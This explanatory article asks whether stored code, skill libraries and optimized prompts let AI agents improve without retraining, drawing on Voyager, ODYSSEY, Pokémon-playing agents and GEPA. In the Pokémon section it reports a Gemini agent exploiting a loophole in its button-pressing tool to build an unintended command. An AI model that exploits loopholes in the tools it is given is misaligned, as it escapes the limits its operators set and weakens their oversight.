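# Can skill libraries and self-written tools give an AI agent lasting gains without retraining?

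## Where an agent can keep what it learns

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run programs, open files, browse the web and work through many steps towards a user's goal. The model is usually frozen after training, meaning that its internal numbers don't change while people use it. The agent can still save a program it has just got working, a page of instructions or a better-worded prompt, and load the file again when a similar task comes up. Some researchers expect agents with good files to keep improving on a fixed model, while others think real learning has to change the model itself. Most of this research is recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on stored procedures that change over time, and 103 of them date from the first five months of 2026.

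Suppose a user asks an agent to turn an old weather station's log files into a spreadsheet, and the manufacturer never published the file format. The agent guesses at the layout, writes a parser, gets nonsense and tries again. After about an hour, it has worked out that each record opens with a byte giving its length, times are in seconds from the first day of 1980, and temperatures are in tenths of a degree with the low byte first. The user gets the spreadsheet, but if nobody does anything more, the agent forgets what it found when the session closes. To keep that knowledge, the agent could save the working parser as a script, or the developer could train the model on the transcript of that hour.

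### Weights, context and files

A trained model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, and retraining changes them. The context is the text the model receives for the current task, including anything loaded from files, and it is gone when the session ends. An external store is any set of files outside the weights that an agent can write to in one session and read from in later ones. The harness is the software that runs the agent's tools, manages its files and controls what enters its context.

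Let π_θ(action | c) be the probability that a model with weights θ takes a particular action given context c. The developer sets θ during training, and the harness builds a new c for each step. The external store is not in this expression, so a file f can affect a task x in only two ways. The harness can copy the file's text into the context, which replaces π_θ(action | x) with π_θ(action | x, f). Or a computer can run the file as code, so the model doesn't have to read it and may see only the output. The second way usually depends on the first, because the model needs a line in its context stating that the script exists and what it is for.

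In the weather station example, c fills up with failed parsers during the hour, and the later guesses are better because the agent can read the earlier failures. This is in-context learning, which is improvement with θ held fixed. When the session closes, c empties. If nobody saved anything, next week's agent starts from the same policy as before. If the agent saved the script, θ is still the same but the store has one more file. Training on the transcript changes θ to θ′, which alters the model's behaviour in every context, including ones unrelated to weather stations. This is why researchers have long worried about "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new task damages performance on old ones.

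A skill is a reusable procedure in the external store, written as code, instructions or both. A skill library is a collection of skills from which an agent picks what it needs. In 2023, for example, the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager used a library of programs it had written itself. Li found the word "skill" used for six different things, including small trained add-ons to the model, which belong with the weights under the definitions above. The meaning of "harness" also varies. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to cover the stored memories and skills as well as the software that handles them.

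Hou and colleagues rank the three places by how much effort it takes to write to them and how dependable they are afterwards. Weights take the most effort to change, because training needs data and computation, but they give the steadiest recall. Files are easy to write and easy for a person to inspect, but the agent has to find the right one each time. Context is the quickest to reach, but it is the most volatile and it is small. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) hold at most about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, so a recording like this of the agent's hour with the log files would not fit. Text is far more compact, and the same piece suggests that 40 million tokens of text and audio might cover several months of work experience. For now, though, someone or something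 has to decide what to keep.

### Paying once and paying every time

Inference means running a trained model, and an inference-time gain is an improvement that comes from extra computation at that stage. The term covers two arrangements with very different trade-offs between computation and improvement.

In the first case, the model reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and submits the best, but the extra work answers only one question. In *How well does RL scale* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of an early reasoning model that got most of its advantage from chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. He pointed out that such costs "have to be paid every time" a user wants that level of performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replied that the price of a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of five to ten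 a year, though benchmarks may overstate the capability of the cheaper models. This is a serious reply on affordability, but a user still pays the smaller bill on every task.

In the second arrangement, the agent keeps something from the extra work. Hou and colleagues use persistence to distinguish learning after deployment, which stores something that affects later behaviour, from search and repeated sampling, which can improve a single answer but leave the system unchanged. The weather station example shows how much time this can save. Let H be the time needed to work out the format and r the time needed to find and run the saved script. For n batches of files, an agent that forgets takes nH, while an agent that saves the script takes H + (n − 1)r. If H is an hour and r is a minute, twenty batches take the agent that forgets twenty hours and the agent that saves the script an hour and nineteen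 minutes.

Training adds a one-off cost T and may lower the cost of each later use to some r′, for a total of H + T + (n − 1)r′. On cost alone it beats the script only when (n − 1)(r − r′) is greater than T. Nobody would retrain a model to save a minute on each of twenty batches. For a long set of instructions that a company loads into millions of sessions, the sum could easily come out the other way. (All of this assumes that the script is right and that the next batch has the same layout, which is a lot to assume.)

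### The premise in dispute

Skill libraries challenge the view that gains made at inference time vanish unless someone distills them into the weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In context distillation, both start as the same model, but only the teacher has helpful text f in its context. Training then adjusts the student's weights until its action distribution, π_θ′(action | x), is close to the teacher's, π_θ(action | x, f).

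Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) wrote in *Learning by Distilling Context* that language models do better with instructions and worked reasoning in context but do not internalize these gains, which "disappear when the context tokens are gone". They tested distillation, which trains a student model to give the same answers without that context, on ten language tasks scored by overlap with reference answers. The model scored 43.4 with instructions and examples in context, and the student scored 9.0 without them. After distillation the student scored 34.7 without them, recovering about three quarters of the gap while reading roughly an eleventh as many tokens.

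The same idea works for gains from search. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a loop in which developers boost a model with extra inference, train a new model to match the boosted performance without it, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way from random play to an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best humans are rated in the low 3,000s. With search switched off, the final network still rated 3,055. Training had therefore stored professional-level play in the weights, but much of the program's strength still depended on computation during the game.

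Taken literally, the sentence from Snell and colleagues means that the gains disappear only when the tokens are gone, and a file can bring the tokens back. They are still right that rereading the text takes computation every time and that the text may outgrow the context window, but neither problem means that a saved gain is lost.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, reported that a model co-writing an essay would start making good suggestions after several paragraphs of correction, but that this understanding was "lost by the end of the session". He doubted that written notes would solve the problem, arguing that nobody could teach the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one better instructions. He also described Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, undoing a hard-won optimization because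 an automatic summary of the session had left out the reason for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning* that one could put a set of curated examples into the context. That seems a fair answer for matching a writer's style, and a better summary might have prevented the Claude Code mistake. The saxophone example is harder to dismiss because the ability may be impossible to put into words.

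*Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the premise that everything a model learns in context "vanishes when the conversation ends". It compares the model to a patient who can no longer form new memories, and external files to the patient's notebooks. The post accepts that agents with such files work well, but questions whether a model with fixed weights can form new abstractions or can only recombine the ones it has.

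Byrnes (2026) states that doubt as a firm claim in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. In the discussion under the post, he says that real understanding has to be "in the weights, not the context window". He separates keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and thinks that scratchpads and longer contexts help only with the first. One commenter objected that a model can leave notes to itself, such as where to look first the next time a certain bug appears. Byrnes answered that such notes are not adequate for "real" continual learning, because a model whose weights have not changed would understand its own notes on a wholly new subject no better than it understood the textbook. Another commenter argued that finding one's way around an unfamiliar code base involves some learning, and Byrnes replied that mixing familiar ideas in new ways requires none. By that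 standard the agent learned nothing from the weather station, since its training had already covered byte order and clocks that start in 1980. Even under a broader definition of learning, the example is an easy case for files, because the finding is short, easy to check and made of familiar parts.

### What "lasting" could mean

A gain can last in three senses, and a gain that lasts in one sense may not last in another. The weakest sense is surviving the end of the session. Anything held only in the context is lost at that point, but a saved script and a retrained model both remain. The premise that lasting gains require retraining is therefore false if taken literally.

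A gain might also carry over to new tasks. Suppose a second weather station has newer firmware that adds a humidity reading to each record. The script written for the first station may crash or, worse, produce plausible but wrong numbers. A note on how the agent worked out the first layout might be more useful than the script. Training on the transcript could make the model quicker with odd formats in general, or it could teach it only this one.

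Last, a gain might survive a change of model. When the developer switches to a new model, the script still works if the new agent can run the same programming language. The retrained weights don't transfer, so the developer has to train the new model from the transcript, if it was saved. Li's comparison of methods follows this pattern: text skills carry over between models, code carries over wherever the same runtime is available, and trained add-ons do not carry over. The new model may not need the script, though, since a stronger model might work out the format quickly on its own.

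Hou and colleagues say that ability held in files transfers less readily than ability held in weights. Letta, a company that builds software for agents with long-term memory, says that agents able to carry their memories across model generations "will outlast any single foundation model". These claims are compatible because the first is about moving to a new project or framework, and the second is about replacing the underlying model. Both could be true of the same weather-station script.

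### Four positions

Some researchers think files are enough, a view stated most plainly in Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025). They want agents to learn by updating the text that conditions the model and leaving its weights alone, although Letta concedes in *Towards agents that learn* that present techniques for this are "fairly limited and rudimentary". Byrnes and others think only changes to the weights will do, because notes can supply facts to a model but cannot give it an understanding that it lacks. Sceptics about skill libraries suspect that much of the apparent gain comes from the model's existing ability, and they can cite a benchmark in Li's survey on which frequent use of skills did not reliably mean that the skills helped. Hou and colleagues think both files and weights are needed. In their view, context, files and weights should each hold what suits the resources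 it requires and how quickly it changes, and abilities should move between them as they prove useful.

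## The case for stored code

The best-known evidence that files can partly replace training comes from the video game Minecraft, which puts the player in a randomly generated landscape of blocks and sets no goal. Most players start by gathering wood for a wooden pickaxe, which lets them mine stone for a better one, and work up through iron to diamond. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays by writing small programs and saving the ones that work. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the programs, and the researchers could access it only through prompts, so its weights did not change.

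Programmers can build large applications because they reuse smaller pieces that already work, such as sorting routines, instead of rewriting them each time. Wang and colleagues thought an agent could build up its abilities in the same way. Each program it saves makes some harder program easier to write, so the gains should compound. Saving one file doesn't change the others, so the agent also shouldn't forget what it learned earlier.

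### How Voyager fills its library

Each cycle begins with GPT-4 choosing a task. The prompt describes the agent's situation, including its inventory, its health, nearby blocks and creatures, and the time of day. It also lists the tasks the agent has completed and failed. Following the prompt's instructions, GPT-4 proposes one next step that is new but not yet too hard, such as smelting iron or killing a zombie, with the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.

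GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt contains basic commands that the researchers supplied, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and the code of five stored skills that look relevant. It also includes an instruction to keep the function general, because later functions will build on it.

The function runs in the game, and the next prompt includes any messages from the game, for instance that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots, and any errors from the JavaScript interpreter. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and changed it to a wooden axe after reading the error. A second instance of GPT-4, acting as critic, checks the agent's state against the task to decide whether it succeeded and, if it failed, suggests what to change. After four failed rounds Voyager picks another task, though the curriculum can return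 to the failed one later.

When the critic approves a program sᵢ, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, dᵢ. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, e(dᵢ), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The library stores the pairs (e(dᵢ), sᵢ). For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for how to do it. Voyager embeds that draft together with the latest feedback from the game and puts the five programs with the closest descriptions into GPT-4's prompt. In a check of 309 retrievals, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5%.

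Voyager relies heavily on the commands it is given. `mineBlock` finds a block, walks to it and collects it, so the agent never has to learn how to move, which is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to store skills for a robot. The library can also grow only where text is enough to confirm success. Voyager's version of GPT-4 couldn't see the screen, so the curriculum prompt ruled out building things. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) later gave the agent screenshots and a newer model, GPT-4o, and had it build poles, walls, stairs, portals and pyramids. The critic approved 20 of 50 attempts, and two of those approvals were wrong. In Voyager's design, a wrong approval adds a program that doesn't work to the library.

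### Skills that call other skills

One of Voyager's published skills, `catchFiveFishSafely`, shows how composition works. It checks the inventory for a fishing rod and calls `craftFishingRod` if there isn't one. Then it explores until it finds water, walks to the edge and casts five times, recasting whenever something interrupts the fishing. Because the rod-making code already existed, GPT-4 could get a rod with a single line instead of working out the recipe again.

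Stored code could matter a great deal for long tasks. Suppose a task needs m procedures, and a model has probability p of writing each one correctly on the first try. If the errors are independent, it writes the whole program correctly with probability pᵐ, which is about 25% for m = 13 and p = 0.9. If the library already has twelve of the procedures, the model has to write only one, and its chance rises to 90%. Stored procedures can fail too, so let q be the probability that each one works when called. The chance is then qᵐ⁻¹p, or about 80% when q is 0.99. Real errors aren't independent, and an agent can repair its mistakes over several rounds, but stored procedures still make long programs more feasible, provided they are very reliable.

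Another published skill falls short of that. `craftWoodenPlanks` checks the inventory for a log and, if it finds none, calls `mineWoodLog` to fetch one. It never checks the inventory again, so it doesn't know what kind of log it now has, and the crafting step fails. The program works if the agent already has a log, which is presumably how it got past the critic. It also works on a second call, because the log from the first call is then in the inventory. A single successful run tests only the path the program took on that run.

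Later systems have built more layers of skills on top of one another. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) compares Voyager with a successor, PSN, that organizes its skills as a network of programs calling one another. PSN learned to obtain obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava and that only a diamond pickaxe can mine. A single skill makes the bucket, brings water to the lava and mines the obsidian, mostly by calling skills PSN had already learned. In the same comparison, Voyager progressed steadily up to iron tools but slowed down a lot at the diamond stage.

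Composition also requires maintaining the library. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) tested a Voyager-style agent in Crafter, a simpler survival game in the style of Minecraft. The agent added a function after every episode, never edited old ones, and ended up with 483 near-duplicates. It scored 14.7%, the lowest of the methods compared. Even in Voyager's own published examples, names such as `smeltFiveRawIronV2` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0` suggest that the instruction to write general functions only partly worked. A function that smelts exactly five pieces of iron is of little use when the agent needs a different amount.

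### What the library added

Voyager's headline results come from a model several generations old, and the rival agents were early general-purpose designs that the researchers had to adapt to Minecraft themselves. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as its rivals. It made its first wooden tool after six rounds on average. AutoGPT, a popular program of the time that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them, took 92 rounds. The claim that Voyager progressed up to 15.3 times faster comes from this comparison.

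The library can't explain much of that speed. When Wang and colleagues removed it, Voyager still made a wooden tool in seven rounds, about 13 times faster than AutoGPT. Without the library, it reached stone tools sooner (nine rounds, against eleven with it) and iron tools later (29 against 21). Each version was run only three times, so neither difference means much. Other parts of the design mattered more. Replacing the curriculum with randomly chosen tasks cut the number of items discovered by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%.

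The library's effect showed up later in the runs. Without the library, the agent's rate of discovery levelled off, and none of the three runs produced a diamond tool within 160 rounds. One of the three runs with the library produced one, at round 102. The composition argument predicts this delay, since an agent that has just started has no stored skills to compose. But one success in three runs against none in three is very weak evidence.

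The figures also depend on the combination of model and prompts. Smyth and Suglia reran Voyager with GPT-4o, starting from an empty library. It needed 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, and it made an iron pickaxe within the 30-round limit in only two of three runs. They suspected that prompts written for the original GPT-4 suited the newer model less well.

### The test in a new world

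The most important test of the library's lasting value came after the exploration runs. Wang and colleagues emptied Voyager's inventory, moved it to a freshly generated world and gave it four tasks it hadn't done before. It had three attempts at each task, of up to 50 rounds each. None of the four target items appears in the published lists of what Voyager had collected, but one exploration run had yielded diamonds, gold ingots and redstone, which are ingredients for three of the target items. The table shows the average number of rounds, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

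| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | none (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| AutoGPT | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |

Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts with its library and in eleven of twelve without it. So GPT-4 could work out almost everything the library gave it again from scratch in the same harness. The library mainly saved effort, cutting the average across the four tasks from about 30 rounds to 19. The saving was largest on the diamond pickaxe (47%) and smallest on the lava bucket (22%).

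When effort is limited, saving it can let an agent finish tasks it otherwise couldn't. The averages suggest that if the researchers had stopped every attempt after 25 rounds, Voyager would usually have finished all four tasks with its library and would often have run out of rounds without it. Similarly, in a long project made up of many such tasks, saving a third of the effort at each step could determine whether the agent finishes. That is a good practical reason to keep a library. But this experiment couldn't have shown that stored code lets an agent go beyond what its model could have worked out with more time, because the version without the library already had a nearly perfect score.

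The library made a bigger difference for AutoGPT, which failed all twelve attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's programs. Both agents used the same GPT-4, but AutoGPT treated a subgoal as complete if the code ran without an error, and it had no critic to check whether the agent had got the item. Voyager's programs had passed such a check before they went into the library, so AutoGPT could benefit from another agent's testing, which is an advantage of keeping results in files. Even with the library, AutoGPT did much worse than Voyager did without one, which suggests that good feedback during the task helped more than good code from earlier tasks.

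### A ready-made library for a small model

*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave a much weaker model a large library that it didn't have to write, with 40 basic skills and 183 composed ones. A composed skill checks for what it needs and calls other skills to get whatever is missing. `mineDiamond`, for example, looks for an iron pickaxe and, if there is none, calls the skill that makes one, which may call others, down to collecting wood. The whole chain involves 13 skills. Of 120 trials of the library, 21.7% produced a diamond within five minutes, 92.5% within ten, and all within fifteen.

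Their agent ran on versions of Meta's LLaMA-3, including a small one with eight billion weights. Without the library, the small model mostly couldn't write code that ran. With it, the agent explored the game more successfully than Voyager did on GPT-4o-mini or GPT-3.5. This looks more like new ability than anything in the Voyager experiments, since no plausible number of extra rounds would have helped a model that could hardly write a working program.

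Liu and colleagues concluded that an 8B model with their library performs about as well as Voyager with GPT-4. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they relied on Voyager's published results instead of rerunning it with GPT-4, which they estimated would cost thousands of dollars per experiment. They cited the example of a run in which their agent collected 37 different items in 80 rounds.

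Their main 8B model had also had extra training, on more than 390,000 questions and answers drawn from the Minecraft Wiki. They tested it and the original model with the same library in 13 scenarios, most of them fights for which the agent had to plan and make its own equipment. The original model succeeded in 43 of 104 attempts and the retrained one in 72, while Voyager with GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 24 of 39. So the library enabled the original model to succeed 41% of the time, but the model also had to be retrained to beat Voyager's 62%.

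Another set of tests shows how much of the planning was in the code. For eight farming tasks, such as milking a cow or making sugar, Liu and colleagues stopped skills from fetching their own prerequisites, so the model had to work out that it needed a bucket before it could collect milk. With the same skills, GPT-4o succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts, the retrained 8B model in 24, and the small open models Qwen2-7B and Baichuan2-7B in 11 and 5. A library can make up for a model's poor planning if its programs contain the plan, but the model's own ability matters a great deal if they contain only the separate steps.

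### Agents that write their own tools

Agents of 2025 and 2026 are much better programmers than GPT-4 was in 2023, and some of them have played long commercial games with tools they wrote themselves. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented examples, which are runs of Pokémon games. These games take a player dozens of hours to explore, solve puzzles and fight through. The Gemini Plays Pokémon project used Google's Gemini models to finish Pokémon Blue in May 2025, Yellow Legacy in hard mode in August and Crystal in November, the first time an AI system had completed several of these games.

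For Blue, people wrote the specialist helpers, including one for finding paths and one for puzzles with boulders. From Yellow Legacy onwards, they gave the model general tools for running code, creating helpers and keeping notes, and left it to build the rest. The model wrote its own pathfinders and scripts without being asked. It also found a loophole in the tool that pressed buttons for it, and used it to make a general command for entering long sequences of button presses. People still watched the runs and improved the harness, so the victories don't show what an agent can do with self-written tools alone. The choice of model also mattered, since with the same harness on Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

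Karten and colleagues then removed people from the process. Their Continual Harness starts with a screenshot, a text map of the visible area and the buttons. At regular intervals, the same model that plays the game reviews its recent play, looks for problems such as walking in circles, and edits its prompt, helpers, skills and notes. The game never restarts, so the agent can repair a failed skill soon afterward and use it again in the same run.

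With the self-editing harness, the strongest model, Gemini Pro, reached all 31 milestones on Pokémon Emerald for a median cost of $130. The milestones run up to the third of the game's eight gyms. Without the harness, the same model reached 98% of them for $215. The agent could do nearly everything without stored skills, but with them it spent about 40% less. Voyager's new-world test had a similar result three years earlier.

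The most direct evidence that a stored skill improved comes from navigation. Karten and colleagues compared the routes produced by the agent's best navigation skills with the shortest possible routes. At the start of a 24-hour run, the skills' routes were nearly 50% longer than the shortest ones. The gap soon fell to less than 10% and stayed there until the end, though the model's weights did not change. Most of these skills were wrappers around textbook pathfinding methods, which the model already knew from training. It still had to learn how to make them work in this particular game, and the code preserved what it learned.

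Reusing an old library in a new run gave mixed results. On Emerald, agents that inherited a library reached between 96% and 100% of the milestones for $110 to $140, about the same as agents that started from scratch, even though nearly all their skill calls went to inherited skills. The results reported for Pokémon Red are inconsistent. According to the main text, agents that inherited a library and kept editing it were more efficient at every milestone than agents that started from scratch. According to the appendix, an agent with the same setup fell behind even the agent with no skills after it stopped using its inherited helpers and wrote worse ones. In both games, the agents never used most of the skills they had written, as sceptics of skill libraries would expect.

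The benefit also depended on the model. Gemini Flash, a cheaper model, reached 80% of the milestones with an inherited library that kept changing and 77% without one, but the library raised the cost from $30 to $42. Flash-Lite, the weakest model, reached 20% with the plain interface and between 3% and 13% with any version of the self-editing harness. A small model did well in Minecraft when Liu and colleagues supplied the library, whereas Flash-Lite had to write and maintain its own, or use one while keeping track of the rest of the harness.

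### What code has over other ways of storing a skill

People who favour stored code point out that a script carries out the same instructions every time, usually without another call to the model, whereas a model may handle the same request differently on two occasions. The script's results can still vary with the environment. For example, `mineDiamond` sometimes took less than five minutes and sometimes more than ten. The model also has to call the program correctly, and that step isn't reliable in the way the program is.

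In the Yellow Legacy run, the agent wanted to fly to the Power Plant and kept overshooting in the menu. It wrote a tool called `fly_menu_navigator` and left itself a note to trust the tool's output. Then it called the tool in the wrong format. The harness ignored the call and pressed the Down button, which the agent took for the tool's advice. It sent the same faulty call 842 times. The episode lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, and ended only when the agent had scrolled past every destination and realized that the Power Plant wasn't one of them. The note was as harmful as the faulty call because it gave the agent a reason to ignore the screen.

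People can also inspect code. Anyone who knows some JavaScript can find the fault in `craftWoodenPlanks` by reading a dozen lines and fix it by adding another. Nobody can find a comparable fault by reading a model's weights. Easy inspection is part of the appeal of the Agent Skills format, which *EvoSkill* (2026) places in a line of work going back to Voyager. *EvoSkill* describes each skill as a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, some scripts. The agent sees a short description of every skill at the start and opens the instructions only when it needs them. People still write most of these skills by hand, so a person has usually read them at least once. Inspection gets harder when an agent writes hundreds of functions without being asked for them.

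The last advantage is that new skills don't overwrite old ones. Wang and colleagues said that their library reduces catastrophic forgetting for this reason, though none of their experiments retested the agent on its early tasks. Voyager may still fail to retrieve a stored program, because it retrieves only five skills at a time and near-duplicates can take up those places.

An agent that can edit its files can also destroy them. The Yellow Legacy agent deleted an older menu tool to make room for `fly_menu_navigator`. A developer with a backup could have restored that one tool without changing anything else. Developers keep backups of weights too, but restoring an earlier set usually erases everything the model has learned since.

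## The case for improved prompts and written instructions

Code suits procedures that a computer can carry out exactly, such as decoding a log file or finding a route across a map. Many other useful lessons are more naturally kept as text for the model to read, such as that an archive uses two names for the same statistic, or that the agent tends to give up on searches too early. Some researchers think good text can replace much of the training that developers now do. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim of this kind. Across six tasks, its program for improving prompts beat a widely used training method by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

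The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the better-than-average attempts more likely. GRPO typically needs tens of thousands of complete attempts, or rollouts. GEPA changes only the prompts.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

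GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, needs a starting prompt, some example tasks, and a grader that returns a score and preferably some comments in words. It learns from some of the tasks and keeps the rest as a validation set for comparing prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of prompts and runs it on three of the learning tasks.
2. A model reads the traces (the full record of reasoning, tool calls and outputs) along with the scores and comments. It works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
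3. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three tasks and discards it if the score doesn't improve.
4. If the score does improve, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every validation task.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. In one case, it turned a one-line prompt for writing the second query in a two-step search into about a page of advice. According to that advice, the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

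The choice of parent prompt matters a great deal. Suppose an agent converts weather-station logs, its score is the share of readings it gets right, and the validation set has three logs. Prompt A is the original one-line instruction, B adds advice on byte order, and C adds advice on finding the clock's start date. The scores below are invented. The last two columns give each prompt's chance of becoming the parent before and after the round.

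| Prompt | Log 1 | Log 2 | Log 3 | Average | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D (new) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | 1/2 |

B is best on two logs and C on one, so GEPA picks B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Suppose it picks C. The traces show the agent reading two-byte numbers in the wrong order, so the model writes D, which keeps C's advice on dates and adds a line on byte order. D beats C on the learning tasks and joins the pool. On the validation logs, D does at least as well as C everywhere and better on two of the three, so GEPA can no longer pick C. It can still pick B, which remains the best on log 2. B and D are now each best or joint best on two logs, so they have equal chances in the next round.

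The prompts left in the draw form the Pareto front. Each is best on some task, and no other prompt is at least as good on every task and better on one. A program that always revised the prompt with the highest average would have chosen B and never built on C. When Agrawal and colleagues tested that simpler rule on four tasks, it raised the average score by 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for sampling from the Pareto front.

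### Learning from words and learning from scores

GRPO reduces attempt *i* to a score rᵢ and computes its advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s, where r̄ is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When every attempt in a group fails, all the scores equal the average and the group provides no training signal. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, all twelve attempts in a group will fail with probability 0.95¹², or about 54%. Even in a mixed group, the scores show only which attempts went better, not which step made the difference.

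A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, so 24,000 of them carry at most three kilobytes, roughly the size of a 500-word note. A single compiler error message can give the faulty line and the reason it failed. In one of the GEPA tasks, the grader's comments listed which documents the agent had found and which it had missed. A model that can already interpret such comments can use them to propose a likely fix, whereas GRPO can reinforce a fix only after the model has come across it by chance.

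This is a good argument for learning from text, though the extra words help only if the model reads them correctly. GEPA still uses scores to catch bad lessons, and most of its rollouts are for validation. The argument also doesn't show whether lessons should stay in the prompt or be trained into the model's weights. A developer could use the same comments to produce better answers and then train the model on those answers, much as context distillation trains a model to behave as if its instructions were still in the prompt.

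*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that falls between GEPA and GRPO. It samples groups of attempts as GRPO does, but a model compares the attempts in words and adds the resulting lessons to the context, while the weights stay frozen.

### How strong the comparison with GRPO is

Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The table gives the test scores.

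| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
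| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Almost all of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia. On the other four tasks its lead averages less than one point, and on AIME it lost by six points. This fits the argument about information, because the comments listed the missing documents in the search tasks. "6% better on average" is therefore a poor guide to how GEPA would do on a task without such helpful comments.

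The figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA kept searching and used 3,593 in total. Averaged over the six tasks, its full budget was about a sixth of GRPO's. However, the 24,000 includes only GRPO's training rollouts, while GEPA's total includes validation, so a like-for-like count would favour GEPA more.

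The GRPO baseline was modest. For the main results, the researchers used LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They ran it for 500 steps and chose the learning rate and two other settings by trying several values by hand. They trained all of the weights only on a simplified version of HoVer, where GEPA led by a similar margin. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts and lost one on IFBench, which seems to reflect an ineffective training run more than the limit of what training can do. IFBench is also a harsh test, since its test instructions are of kinds absent from the training set. The results show that GEPA can beat an inexpensive training run on a small model, but not that it would beat a well-tuned run on a large one.

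Many developers use models whose weights they can't train, so this comparison doesn't matter to them. On one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, and the runs for all six tasks cost $86. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average, to 62.0.

Text can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level programs for a recent type of AMD chip. After up to ten rounds of corrections each, the programs used an average of 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. GEPA then used the compiler's error messages to look up relevant passages in the technical manuals and worked the lessons into a prompt. With that one prompt, GPT-4o reached 27% without consulting the manuals. The researchers optimized and scored the prompt on the same set of programs, so the result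 doesn't show how well it would work for new ones.

### Results on newer models

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two recent reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, GEPA raised DeepSeek's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On HotpotQA it helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones, which left no search queries to write. The advice that had helped so much before would therefore have been useless.

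They also tested a related method from *SkillOpt* (2026), which trains a single document of instructions. A model proposes small edits, and the method keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of validation tasks. The finished documents in *SkillOpt* are under 2,000 tokens long and result from only one to four accepted edits.

A validation gate can let through changes that were merely lucky. If an optimizer tries k versions on the same n tasks and keeps the best, luck alone will make the winner look better than the original by roughly

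(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k),

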